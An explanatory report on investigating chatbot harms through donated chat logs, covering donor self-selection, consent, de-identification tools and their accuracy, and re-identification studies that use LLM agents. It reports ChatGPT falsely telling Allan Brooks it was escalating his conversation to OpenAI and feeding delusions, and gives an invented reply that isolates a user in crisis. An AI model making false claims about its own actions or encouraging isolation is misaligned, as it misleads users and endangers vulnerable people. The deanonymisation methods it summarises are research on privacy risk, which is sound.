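Accounts can cover people whose logs are gone, and they describe consequences that may not appear in a log, such as a divorce or a hospital admission. But nobody checked these accounts against conversations or medical records, so "validated by the chatbot" reflects only what someone remembered. The rate of isolation differed by 54 percentage points between first-hand and second-hand reports, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who wrote the account. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signals and do not claim to establish prevalence or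 cause.

The reports also can't count as independent confirmation of the 19 logs, because some people may have contributed to both through the support group. The group's chief executive co-wrote the paper, though King's College London researchers did the coding and analysis. Two of those researchers have OpenAI funding for other work.

### Allan Brooks's log

Some users share their chat logs without joining a study. In May 2025, ChatGPT began to convince Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. He later sent The New York Times his entire chat history. According to the newspaper's report, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, the transcript ran to more than 3,000 pages, with 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT. With his permission, reporters showed parts of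 the transcript to outside experts and to OpenAI.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also read the transcripts with Brooks's permission, Futurism reports. Adler pointed out that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. The log shows that ChatGPT made this claim, but Adler would have needed OpenAI's records to learn whether anyone there had noticed the conversation by other means.

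Investigators should also ask users about other chatbots. After about three weeks, Brooks broke free of his delusion with help from Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). A ChatGPT export would not include the Gemini conversation, which may be the best evidence of what a more sceptical reply could have achieved.

A single log opened in this way lets several people examine the same evidence and disagree about it. But publicity also affects who comes forward next. Brooks helped Moore and colleagues find participants, and they advertised their study through a news feature about chatbot delusions. About half of their 19 logs involve pseudoscientific theories. That share may be typical of delusional conversations, or people may have come forward because they recognised themselves in stories like Brooks's.

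### WildChat and the missing comparison group

The older public collection, WildChat, gathered conversations through an outside chatbot service built on OpenAI's models. It is huge, but Karnam and colleagues found that about 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation. Just 837 met the activity requirements for their own study. They compared 300 of those with their 300 donors:

| Average | Active WildChat users | ChatGPT donors |
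|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Time from first to last activity | 333 days | 714 days |

WildChat's users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared and may have held back, whereas people who donate an old export wrote most of it before they had heard of the study. Donated exports therefore have an advantage for research on harm, because someone who expects strangers to read a conversation is unlikely to mention suicidal thoughts in it.

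Donations from ordinary users could also give the delusion studies the comparison group they lack. Karnam and colleagues recruited donors without selecting for harm, and judged that ChatGPT presented itself as humanlike in 47.1% of its messages to them. Their definition of humanlike is probably broader than a claim to be sentient, so the figure can't be compared with the 21.2% in the delusion logs. But it does show that a behaviour may be common in harmed users' chats simply because it is common in chats generally.

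A better study would apply the same 28 codes to both groups, matched for amount of use and chatbot model. If harmed users still received far more claims of sentience, the case against the chatbot would be stronger, though users who keep asking whether it is alive would also receive more such claims.

### Who donates, and how much

People who donate logs of harmful conversations must have recognised the harm, kept the chats and felt able to let strangers read them. Two support groups, one for affected users and one for people close to them, have over 300 members in total, according to CBS News. Even among people who have sought help, then, few have taken part in the log studies. Paying a broader group of users for their logs adds people with no complaint, but selects for those who need the money and have little they want to keep private.

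More people might donate their chat logs if it were easier. In *Beyond Red Teaming*, published by Tech Policy Press, researchers at New York University argued that every extra step drives people away and makes the sample worse. They asked AI companies to build donation into their products. But a company that did so would have some control over who was asked, so researchers would want it to invite a random sample of users.

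Donors also decide how much to give. Five of the 19 people in the delusion study supplied a single conversation, and eight sent PDF or Word files, which lacked times and model names. A donor may save only the worst conversation in good faith, but that file won't show how the chatbot behaved the rest of the time. An investigator should ask for a full official export and a list of anything the donor has deleted or held back. Donors can edit even an official export, so the investigator should still compare it with the company's copy.

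Interviews reduce some of these doubts. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people, several of whom described starting with practical tasks and coming to believe that the chatbot was alive. Moore and colleagues say that many of their log donors gave interviews for this research and that the accounts matched the logs. Journalists had separately confirmed real-life events in some of the cases. This evidence makes it unlikely that the transcripts were invented, but it does little to rule out self-selection, because the people interviewed had also chosen to come forward.

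### People who did not or could not agree

Donated chatbot logs can reveal private facts about people other than the user, such as a sister's abortion or a colleague's drinking. *Beyond Red Teaming* argued that these logs avoid the privacy problem of social media feeds, which are full of other people's posts, because OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their conversations. But those terms settle ownership only between the user and OpenAI, and can't give the user the right to disclose other people's private information.

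Asking everyone named in a log for permission is rarely practical, and contacting them could expose the user. Researchers can reduce the intrusion by replacing other people's names with pseudonyms before anyone reads the text, and by leaving out uploaded files unless the investigation needs them. They can also paraphrase examples instead of quoting them, and remove details such as drug names, places, and combinations of job and illness, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. These steps protect people's identities from the public better than from the research team, who may still recognise someone.

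Children are largely missing from donated logs, although some of the most serious allegations concern them. Research rules generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. This works badly when the child has confided in a chatbot about the parent. An independent clinician or advocate could talk to the child alone, and the researchers could promise not to show the parent the log unless someone is in danger.

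When a user has died, the family may have a copy of the chat logs and want researchers to study it. One of the 19 people in the delusion study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. US federal research rules protect only living people, so an ethics board may have no formal duty to consider what the dead user would have wanted. The board should still consider it, and should check whether close relatives disagree about donating the logs.

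The hardest case may be a donor who is still unwell. In 30 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, symptoms were continuing when the report was written. A user who believes that ChatGPT has helped them discover a new physics might donate the log so that scientists will finally see the proof, then be horrified a year later that they shared it. Having a delusion doesn't automatically make a person unable to consent, but researchers should have a clinician check that the donor understands what the study is for.

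A user in crisis, or someone the user trusts, can download the chat log now and keep it unread. After recovering, the user can decide whether to share it with researchers. This protects the evidence from deletion without holding the user to a decision made during a crisis.

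## Removing identifying details from conversation text

Most people who study a chat log should see a version without identifying details, whether the log comes from a court, a company or a family. Producing that version involves finding the details, replacing them, reviewing the result by hand and measuring what was missed. The process can miss a name and expose someone, or needlessly remove text and destroy the evidence investigators were looking for.

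An invented conversation shows both problems. At 2:40 a.m. on Saturday 14 March 2026, a user types, "its dana. priya found my pills on tuesday and rang dr okafor. im at my sisters in whitby now, 07700 900142". The chatbot replies, "Don't call Priya tonight, Dana. I understand you better than she does. If it gets worse, call 988."

That reply has two serious faults. It discourages Dana from contacting Priya, who had just called a doctor, and it gives the US crisis line to someone in an English town. An investigator can notice the first fault only by knowing what Priya did, and the second only by knowing which country Dana is in.

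### Finding the details

The simplest tools use pattern rules, which describe the shape of an identifier. A rule for 11 digits beginning with 07 would find Dana's phone number. Names have no fixed shape, so these tools would find "Priya" only if someone had put it on a list of names to remove. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs for removing personal details, all of which include a rule for known names.

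A trained tagger can find names that aren't on a predefined list because it learns from labelled examples to recognise people, places and dates by the words around them. Microsoft Presidio, a free and widely used tool, combines a tagger with pattern rules. Mehta and colleagues used Presidio on the donated logs of people who had experienced delusions.

Taggers can depend heavily on capital letters and punctuation, which people in distress may leave out. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 tutoring sessions from which a US platform had removed personal details with Presidio and some rules of its own. They found 159 names that the software had missed. In examples they wrote to illustrate the problem, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex" only if a comma followed. Dana's message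 has no capital letters, so Presidio might miss every name in it.

Investigators can also ask a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, to list the identifying details. These models handle nicknames and sloppy typing better, but investigators have to give them the original log. Zhou and colleagues sent their requests through a university gateway that kept no copies. Even with that protection, some families will object to sharing the log with any AI company.

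OpenAI (2026) offers a compromise called Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, so the log never has to leave the investigator's computer. OpenAI retrained a small language model to label text instead of writing it. The filter looks for eight kinds of detail: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None of these covers an illness, a job or a family relationship, so many indirect identifiers stay in the text, which preserves evidence but also makes it easier to recognise the people involved.

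### Choosing a replacement

The table shows what four methods could do to Dana's message and what the reader loses.

| Method | The message afterwards | What the reader can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking | "its PERSON. PERSON found my pills on DATE and rang PERSON. im at my sisters in PLACE now, PHONE" | Whom the chatbot told the user not to call; how recently the pills were found; whether the helpline was in the right country |
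| Generalising | "its me. someone i know found my pills this week and rang a doctor. im at my sisters in northern england now" | The exact day; whether "someone I know" is the same person in other conversations |
| Pseudonyms | "its Person A. Person B found my pills four days ago and rang Doctor C. im at my sisters in Town D, England now, Phone E" | The calendar date; whether the doctor's records mention the call |
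| Rewriting | "The user says that a friend found their medication and contacted a doctor." | The exact words; the timing; the country |

By default, Presidio blanks each identifying detail by replacing it with a label for its type, according to *SurrogateShield* (2026). Blanking does the most damage here. The chatbot's advice becomes "Don't call PERSON tonight", where PERSON could be Priya or the doctor. The tool might also blank 988 as a phone number, so researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot gave a crisis line or made up a number.

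Generalising keeps the country, which preserves the evidence that the helpline was wrong, but it requires the editor to interpret the text. For example, Dana never says who Priya is, so an editor who replaces the name with "a friend" adds information that the original log doesn't contain.

Pseudonyms usually work best for logs of an incident, especially if the editor also keeps the country and converts dates into intervals. The editor needs a key that matches each pseudonym to the real name, and should store it separately from the text because anyone who obtains both can recover the real names.

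Replacing "Priya" with a realistic false name such as "Meera", rather than with "Person B", helps if the editor overlooks a real name, because readers can't easily tell which name is real. Zhou and colleagues mention this approach, known as "hiding in plain sight". Readers could mistake a false detail for a true one, so the log should carry a clear warning that it contains invented names.

Rewriting is the best way to prevent people from being recognised by their phrasing, but it removes the wording that investigators need to judge. In the table's rewritten version, Dana's message no longer sounds like someone typing in a crisis at 2:40 a.m. Rewriting the chatbot's reply as well might turn "I understand you better than she does" into "the chatbot offered support". Rewriting is better suited to examples in a published report than to the copy that investigators analyse.

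Replacing individual words is not always enough to hide a person's identity. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) considered publishing its participants' conversations with chatbots, which the participants had agreed to allow. Addresses were easy to replace, but one participant had described becoming an assistant professor in 2018, starting a popular online course in 2020 and moving to a leadership role in industry in early 2023. Even with the topic and the company blanked, this career history could still identify one person, so an editor would have to remove most of it.

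### The medical list of 18 identifiers

The US health privacy law HIPAA sets an older standard for removing identifying details. A hospital can treat a record as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. The list includes names, places smaller than a state, dates directly related to the patient, and identification numbers. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a consumer's conversations with a chatbot, but Zhou and colleagues note that people in other fields use the list because it is simple to apply.

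The list fits Dana's message badly. It would remove Dana's name, the phone number, Whitby, Tuesday and all of the timestamp except the year, so an investigator could no longer tell whether the chatbot gave its advice four days or four months after Priya's call. Yet the list covers only the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Read literally, it allows Dr Okafor's name to stay, and Priya's too if she is a friend who lives elsewhere.

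HIPAA allows a second method, in which an expert assesses the risk of re-identification and documents the reasons for judging it very small. This method suits chat logs better because the expert can consider who will read the text and under what conditions. The expert might keep the intervals between events for a few investigators working under strict rules, but remove them for publication.

### How accurate the tools are

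Researchers usually report two measures. Recall is the share of identifying details that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its removals that were justified:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of identifying details the tool removed, FN (false negatives) is the number it missed, and FP (false positives) is the number of harmless items it removed.

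Dana's conversation contains eight identifying details, counting the repeated names and "tuesday". Suppose a tool removes the phone number, the two capitalised names in the reply and the crisis line. It has found three of the eight details, so its recall is 37.5%. The crisis line did not need to be removed, so three of the tool's four removals were correct and its precision is 75%.

The table gives results from Zhou and colleagues' tutoring sessions and from OpenAI's own tests of Privacy Filter.

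| Tool | Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, two versions | Tutoring sessions | 75% and 78% | 25% and 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tutoring sessions | 71% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tutoring sessions | 73% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Tutoring sessions | 76% | 89% |
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic text in several languages | 98% | 94% |
| Privacy Filter, before tuning | Synthetic medical and legal questions | 80% | 41% |

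In the tutoring sessions, the language models missed about as many identifying details as Presidio did but removed far less harmless text. Presidio had particular trouble with numbers. One version wrongly marked 3,386 items as dates, and the platform's own system had apparently mistaken part of a long division for a driving licence number. Presidio should do better on conversations about a crisis, which contain less arithmetic, but even in the parts of the sessions that weren't about maths its precision was only 35%, compared with 91% for Gemini. A tool that mistakes harmless numbers for identifiers could remove a drug dose or a count of sleepless nights.

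The true recall may be lower than these figures. Zhou and colleagues didn't have the original sessions, so they built their answer key from the details that the platform had already removed, plus those that the platform had missed but a language model found. Any detail that both missed is absent from the key, so it doesn't count as a miss. This method also favours Presidio, which had already found most of the details in the key. Newer language models than those tested may do better.

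In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter's recall fell from 98% on general synthetic text to about 80% on medical and legal questions, which are closer to what people confide in a chatbot. Precision on those questions was low partly because the answer key counted only details about the person asking. Removing a relative's name was scored as an error, though an investigator would want it removed. After OpenAI tuned the filter on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, recall and precision both reached 96%. An investigator with enough similar logs could do the same, but someone would first have to label the private details in them by hand.

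Privacy Filter also depends on nearby clues. In another of OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that appeared alone. Dana types the number at the end of the message without any such phrase. The filter also struggled when a user introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later. A long conversation may contain many such references. For example, a user might explain once that "the captain" is a violent ex-partner and then use only the nickname.

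Average scores can hide failures on the most sensitive details. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For details such as health information, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, recall was 7% for Presidio, 42% for the tagger GLiNER, 57% for Privacy Filter, 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio probably scored so low partly because it isn't set up to look for many of these details. Privacy Filter's score overstates how well it handles sensitive details in general, since much of the score came from identification numbers and the tool still had difficulty with religion.

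An investigator who wants to keep the log on a local computer may do better with a tagger than with a small language model. *RedactionBench* (2026) scored Privacy Filter at 0.58 on its own combined measure, level with the best of a family of older, smaller taggers. The best small language model scored 0.45.

These scores have no fixed meaning because researchers disagree about what counts as an identifier. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relabelled a popular test dataset under stricter rules. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, the stricter rules rejected between 59% and 86% of the items counted under either set of labels. For example, the original labels treated the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. An investigator relying on a published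 recall figure needs to know which details the test counted and whether the text resembled a conversation. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), for instance, tested automatic substitution on real dialogue, but the dialogue came from customer service and its personal details were invented.

### Why 99% recall is not enough

A tool with high recall can still leave identifying details in many logs. If a log has *n* identifying mentions and the tool catches each with probability *r*, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − *rⁿ*, assuming the misses are independent. At 99% recall, about a third of logs with 40 such mentions would still contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

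| Recall on each mention | Average number missed out of 40 | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 98% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 95% | 2 | 87% |
| 76% | 9.6 | Over 99.9% |

Forty mentions is a modest number for someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. With 400 mentions per log, a tool with 99% recall would miss at least one identifying detail in 98% of logs. To reduce that share to 1%, even with only 40 mentions per log, a tool would need recall of about 99.975%, well above any result in the tests described here.

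In practice, misses aren't independent. A tool that misses "priya" in lower case once will probably miss it every time. For the same average recall, fewer logs therefore contain a surviving name, but those that do may contain it dozens of times. In an extreme case, where each log repeats one name 40 times and the tool catches either every mention or none, 99% recall means that 1% of logs leak the name all 40 times.

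Missed identifiers that cluster in one log are also easier to fix, because once someone spots a missed name such as "priya", software can search the whole log for it. In an investigation of a single incident, the user or the family can supply a list of names, nicknames, addresses and employers before the work begins. Using this list would probably catch more identifying details than switching to a better tool, though misspellings would still get through.

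A detail left in the text doesn't always identify someone. "Dana" alone could be any of many people, but "Dr Okafor" and "Whitby" together might lead to a clinic. Even when every listed detail has been removed, the rest of the conversation can still reveal who the user is. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* found that a language model could usually infer a user's country and gender.

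### Reviewing the result by hand

A person who reads the text after the software can catch many of the remaining details. If the software finds 99% of the mentions and the reviewer finds 80% of the rest, the chance that at least one remains in a log with 40 mentions falls from 33% to about 8%. That assumes the reviewer doesn't tend to overlook the same things as the software. A reviewer who knows Dana's family will do better than a stranger, but may also learn things that Dana never meant the family to know.

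The reviewer should read the messages in which the software found nothing, because checking only its removals would reveal needless removals but few of the details it missed. Reading everything may be impractical for a log of several thousand pages, in which case the team can draw a random sample of messages, mark every identifying detail by hand and compare the results with the software's.

The sample that reviewers check for missed details has to be fairly large. If they find 300 identifying details in it and the software missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of details checked. If they find only 30 and the software missed none, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

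Reviewers also have to agree on what to look for. When people checked the labels in Vats and colleagues' dataset, they disagreed most about how sensitive each detail was. Written rules help reviewers agree, particularly on borderline items such as a famous person's name or a public helpline number.

Reviewing conversations for identifying details after publication is too late. The creators of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, used software to remove names and email addresses. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), other researchers then found sensitive information that the software had missed and told the creators, who took further steps to remove it. But anyone who had already downloaded the data could keep the earlier version. Mehta and colleagues plan to avoid this problem by releasing their labels but none of the conversations.

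### Nineteen billion redactions

In the copyright case against it, OpenAI removed too much from the conversations it handed over. The court had ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations, and OpenAI delivered them on 15 December 2025. In their sanctions motion, filed as News Plaintiffs, the publishers say an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang counted 15.4 million logs, which would mean about 1,200 redactions per log.

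The ChatGPT donors whom Karnam and colleagues studied averaged six exchanges per conversation, or 12 messages. If the conversations in the court sample were about as long, the tool made roughly 100 redactions per message. Very few people mention 100 identifying details in one message, so most of the removed text must have been harmless.

At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). She said OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable".

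According to the publishers, OpenAI explained that it had "augmented" an AI redaction tool. It described the result as "intentionally robust". A company sending millions of users' conversations to its opponents' lawyers has good reason to be cautious, because one missed name could harm someone who has nothing to do with the case. But heavy redaction also made it harder for the publishers to find evidence against OpenAI. The court does not appear to have decided whether OpenAI intended this. In its August 2026 reply to the sanctions motion, OpenAI described its work as "one of the largest, most complex, and unprecedented productions in American litigation history", according to MLex.

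OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid many of their names and web domains, which hampered their searches. In a copyright case, those were among the most important words in the logs. A harm investigation would have a similar problem if redaction removed the name of every drug or crisis service because it looked like a company name.

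The publishers also say that OpenAI had already de-identified 78 million conversations by June 2023 for its own tests. If so, it knew how to produce a searchable version, although one good enough for staff might not have been safe to give to outsiders. Cost is unlikely to explain the problem, because an OpenAI employee had estimated that de-identifying 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their working time, plus computing costs.

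A trial run would have helped. The two sides could have agreed on the categories to remove, processed 1,000 conversations and checked the results before OpenAI processed the rest. Instead, it took more than five weeks to get a usable version. The publishers had a judge who could order a new version, but researchers who rely on a company to share data voluntarily would have to accept what it gave them. They should therefore ask for a trial run before they agree to the terms.

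### Project Lily

OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before contractors in its review programme, Project Lily, read ChatGPT conversations. But the company acknowledged to Cox, who had seen internal documents and real prompts, that sensitive details can still get through.

Identifying details can also appear outside the conversation text. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. An investigator who replaced "Whitby" in Dana's message could still leave the name in the stored memory, the conversation's title or the name of an uploaded file.

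Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, Privacy Filter does the first pass. The leaks are unsurprising, since OpenAI's own tests show that the filter misses details, especially when there is little context. OpenAI describes the filter as one layer of protection and warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity. It recommends keeping human review for medical, legal and other sensitive material. Project Lily can't fully follow that advice, because checking the text for leaks means that another person reads the user's private conversation.

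The two episodes don't show that OpenAI applied different standards to the same tool, because it sent the redacted court logs four months before it released Privacy Filter, and the court tool had unspecified additions. Companies can choose how much these tools remove. Privacy Filter, for example, can be set to favour recall (catching more identifying details) or precision (removing fewer harmless ones). Researchers who receive de-identified logs should therefore ask which tool and settings the company used, and how many items it removed in each category. An average of 1,200 removals per conversation would have been an obvious warning.

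Over-redaction is also much easier to notice than a missed identifying detail. The publishers could see the gaps in the text as soon as they opened the files, whereas a user whose name reached a contractor would probably never find out. Complaints from the people using the data will therefore tend to push a company towards removing less, unless someone checks for leaks on the users' behalf.

A company that planned to give European users' chats to researchers would have to tell those users in advance, even if it removed identifying details first. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that the duty to tell users who may receive their data applies when a company collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone.

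### What the remaining text can verify

De-identified text is good evidence of what the chatbot did. With consistent pseudonyms, a reader of Dana's log can see that the chatbot advised against calling the person who had found the pills and claimed to understand Dana better than that person did. If the editor keeps the country and the helpline number, the reader can also see that the number was wrong. Without knowing who Dana is, researchers can count how often the chatbot did such things, compare it with other models and have several people judge the same replies.

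Removing names can distort the evidence in a chat log. If a user has named the chatbot "Lucian" and a tool replaces the name with PERSON, a later message about being in love with PERSON seems to be about a human partner, and the reader misses a sign that the user believes the chatbot is alive. Removing the names of public figures can also hide delusions. A chatbot that agrees that a famous physicist is sending the user secret messages has endorsed a delusion, but if the tool removes the name, a reader could mistake the physicist for a friend of the user. OpenAI lists the needless removal of public names among Privacy Filter's known failures. Editors should keep such names unless they help to identify the user, and should use a separate label for the chatbot.

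The text can't show whose account it was or, apart from the intervals that the editor kept, when the conversation took place.

It also cannot show what happened next. Dana may have called Priya anyway, or the doctor may have visited the next morning. A later message might mention this, but the investigator would have only Dana's word for it.

Investigators can recover some of the removed information without seeing the original text. If the editor numbers every removal, a researcher can ask about a specific one by contacting the person who holds the key to what was removed. The key holder can answer a question like "Did the call to the doctor in removal 4 appear in the medical notes?" with just a yes or no. The key holder should be independent of the company, which might otherwise decide what outsiders can learn about its own conduct.

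Each answer also reveals something about the user. A researcher who learns that the town is in Yorkshire, is on the coast and has fewer than 20,000 people has few places left to consider. The key holder should record every answer and refuse a question if its answer, combined with earlier ones, would make the user too easy to identify.

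## Testing whether people can still be identified

Even after an investigator removes the names from a chat log, a reader may still be able to work out who wrote it. The most direct way to find out is to have someone try before anyone else gets the log. Studies from 2026 show that language models with web search can identify some people in minutes, mostly people with a public professional profile. A person whose death or crime has been in the news is even easier to identify.

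### From a few facts to one person

Re-identification usually takes three steps. The attacker combines indirect identifiers from the text, such as a town, a job and an age, then searches a source that contains names, such as a staff directory or a newspaper, for people who match. Several people may match, so the attacker then checks the best candidate against other details in the text.

Suppose a user lives in a town of 200,000 people, does a job that one person in 500 does, and mentions being 43. If the town has equal numbers of people at each of 80 ages, the number who fit is:

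200,000 × 1/500 × 1/80 = 5

If an attacker has narrowed the possible writers of a chat log to five people, a random guess would be right 20% of the time. One more detail that fits only one of them, such as a recent divorce, would identify the writer.

The calculation is rough because it treats the facts as unrelated. Few children or pensioners have jobs, so the 400 people with this job probably span about 50 ages, and about eight of them would be 43. Other combinations leave fewer candidates. A 24-year-old head teacher, for example, may be the only one in the region. The attacker also needs a source that lists the candidates. A directory of the town's dentists is easy to find, but there is probably no public list of its night cleaners.

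### The AOL and Netflix releases

In 2006, AOL published the search histories of about 657,000 people, replacing each username with a number. Each person's number was the same for all their searches, so reporters from The New York Times could read all of one woman's searches together. She had looked for services in her town and for people with her surname. The reporters found her, and she confirmed the searches were hers. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* lists this as one person identified out of 657,000, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk because the reporters weren't trying to identify everyone.

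Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reanalyzed the AOL data with an agent, a language model that can run searches and decide what to look up next. They left out people who had searched for their own names and chose 40 search histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept appearing. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence.

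In 2006, Netflix released film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov compared them with ratings that people had posted publicly on IMDb. Their method gave more weight to films that few people had rated, allowed for small errors in scores and dates, and accepted a match only if it scored clearly higher than the next best. They calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates would be enough to single out 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. In a trial with a few dozen IMDb users, they found two strong matches but had no list of true identities to check them against.

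Ko and colleagues reran this attack on random groups of 1,000 Netflix users, knowing which record belonged to each user. With only two inexact ratings, the algorithm Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed for the task found the right record up to 60% of the time. GPT-5 found it 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, both working from plain instructions.

Both releases were risky because they kept each person's activity together. Investigators need chat logs grouped the same way to follow a user over months.

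### What the text reveals without names

Language models can often work out facts that a writer never states. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age, job and income. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In an example the researchers made up, a user complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model recognises this as a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

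The researchers then ran the comments through a Microsoft tool that removed places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4 could still infer the location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast. They decided the correct answers themselves, using web searches and the names of the forums, and no Reddit user confirmed them, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers.

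*A False Sense of Privacy* describes a test closer to what an acquaintance could do. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) took real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection and removed identifying details in several ways. They then gave a search program three random facts from an original conversation, reworded, and had it look for the matching redacted copy. The program found the right match 97% of the time with no redaction and 82% of the time after redaction with Microsoft's Azure tool. It was still right 65% of the time after GPT-4o had edited the text in three rounds to defeat GPT-4o's own guesses. The researchers could score every answer because they had made the redacted copies themselves.

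Xin and colleagues also report that 74% of the information survived Azure's redaction. The same measure gives only 85% for unedited text, so the tool removed about 11 percentage points rather than 26. Their attack shows how a colleague who already knows three things about a user could find the user's log and read the rest. It doesn't reveal the name of an unknown user.

Separating a user's conversations only partly protects their identity. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot company could recognise a known customer who returned anonymously. They matched new conversations to older ones by meaning, then checked the matches using account names or scrambled internet addresses and browser settings. At a setting that wrongly matched 10% of unknown users, they correctly linked at least one conversation for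 up to about 10% of WildChat users and for 50–75% of about 30 people who used coding assistants. Software that rewrote the text to disguise its author made little difference.

The WildChat result is weak evidence about any one person but far better than guessing. The researchers could also partly sort unlabelled conversations by author, so someone with a large sample of separate chats might regroup some of them and have more facts about a person to search with.

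### Agents that look for a name

Inferring a person's town is far from enough to identify them. Much of the evidence on whether people can be identified more precisely comes from 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. Its AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and the company redacted some details before publication. The scientists described their projects at length, and research projects often lead to public papers.

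Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the interviewed scientists who mentioned published work and had an agent search for the papers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, turned each interview into a profile and had an agent search for the person. They did the same with users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Ko and colleagues tried to identify people from the interviews and a set of ChatGPT logs. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested all 1,250 interviews, then built their own test set.

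| People targeted | Tools and cost per person | Correctly named | Errors | How the researchers judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who mentioned published work (Li) | Web-search agent; under $0.50 and about 4 minutes | 6 of 24 | 1 of the 7 most confident matches unconfirmed | Compared papers and interviews by hand |
| Scientists who discussed past research (Lermen and colleagues) | Web-search agent; $1–4 | 9 of 33 | 2 wrong names | By hand |
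| Scientists (Ko and colleagues) | Gemini agent with web search | 6 | Counted only supported matches | By hand, against public records |
| All 1,250 interviewees (Wen and Li) | Mainly GPT-5.4-mini with web search | 43 probable matches | Unknown | Same name in at least three of four runs |
| Hacker News users (Lermen and colleagues) | Web-search agent; $1–4 | 226 of 338 | 25 wrong names | Users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers hid the links |
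| Authors of 30 masked ChatGPT conversations (Ko and colleagues) | Gemini agent with web search | 1 person | Counted only supported matches | Logs came from a known group of at most 12 people |
| Real people behind 822 invented interviews (Wen and Li) | 15 model set-ups; the best five took 41–258 seconds on average | 47–48% for the best five | 3–11% of confident answers from the six strongest set-ups | Researchers started from known people |

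The success rates for the Anthropic interviews depend heavily on which interviewees are counted. Li identified 25% of the scientists who mentioned published work, but only 5% of all 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues' nine matches were 27% of the group they chose and 7% of all the scientists. Wen and Li's success rate was 3.4% across all the interviewees, most of whom weren't scientists.

Even those 43 matches are uncertain. In the first pass, the agent reported a confident result for 124 interviews, but in 60 of them it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. Repeating the search removed answers that changed from one run to the next, but an agent can name the same wrong person several times.

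To solve this problem, Wen and Li built a test set from public information about people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They had a model write interviews that those people might have given, without their names. The best set-ups identified nearly half of the people. Averaged across all set-ups, confident answers identified about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's employer, field and publications are easy to look up together. Without web access, three models identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

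Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of these interviews, all of which at least one model had already identified. After the redaction tool Presidio had masked the remaining names and places, at least one of 12 attackers could still identify 85% of them. This was a limited test of redaction, because the interviews had already lost their most obvious identifiers and Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but a log full of invented details can't be used to investigate a harm.

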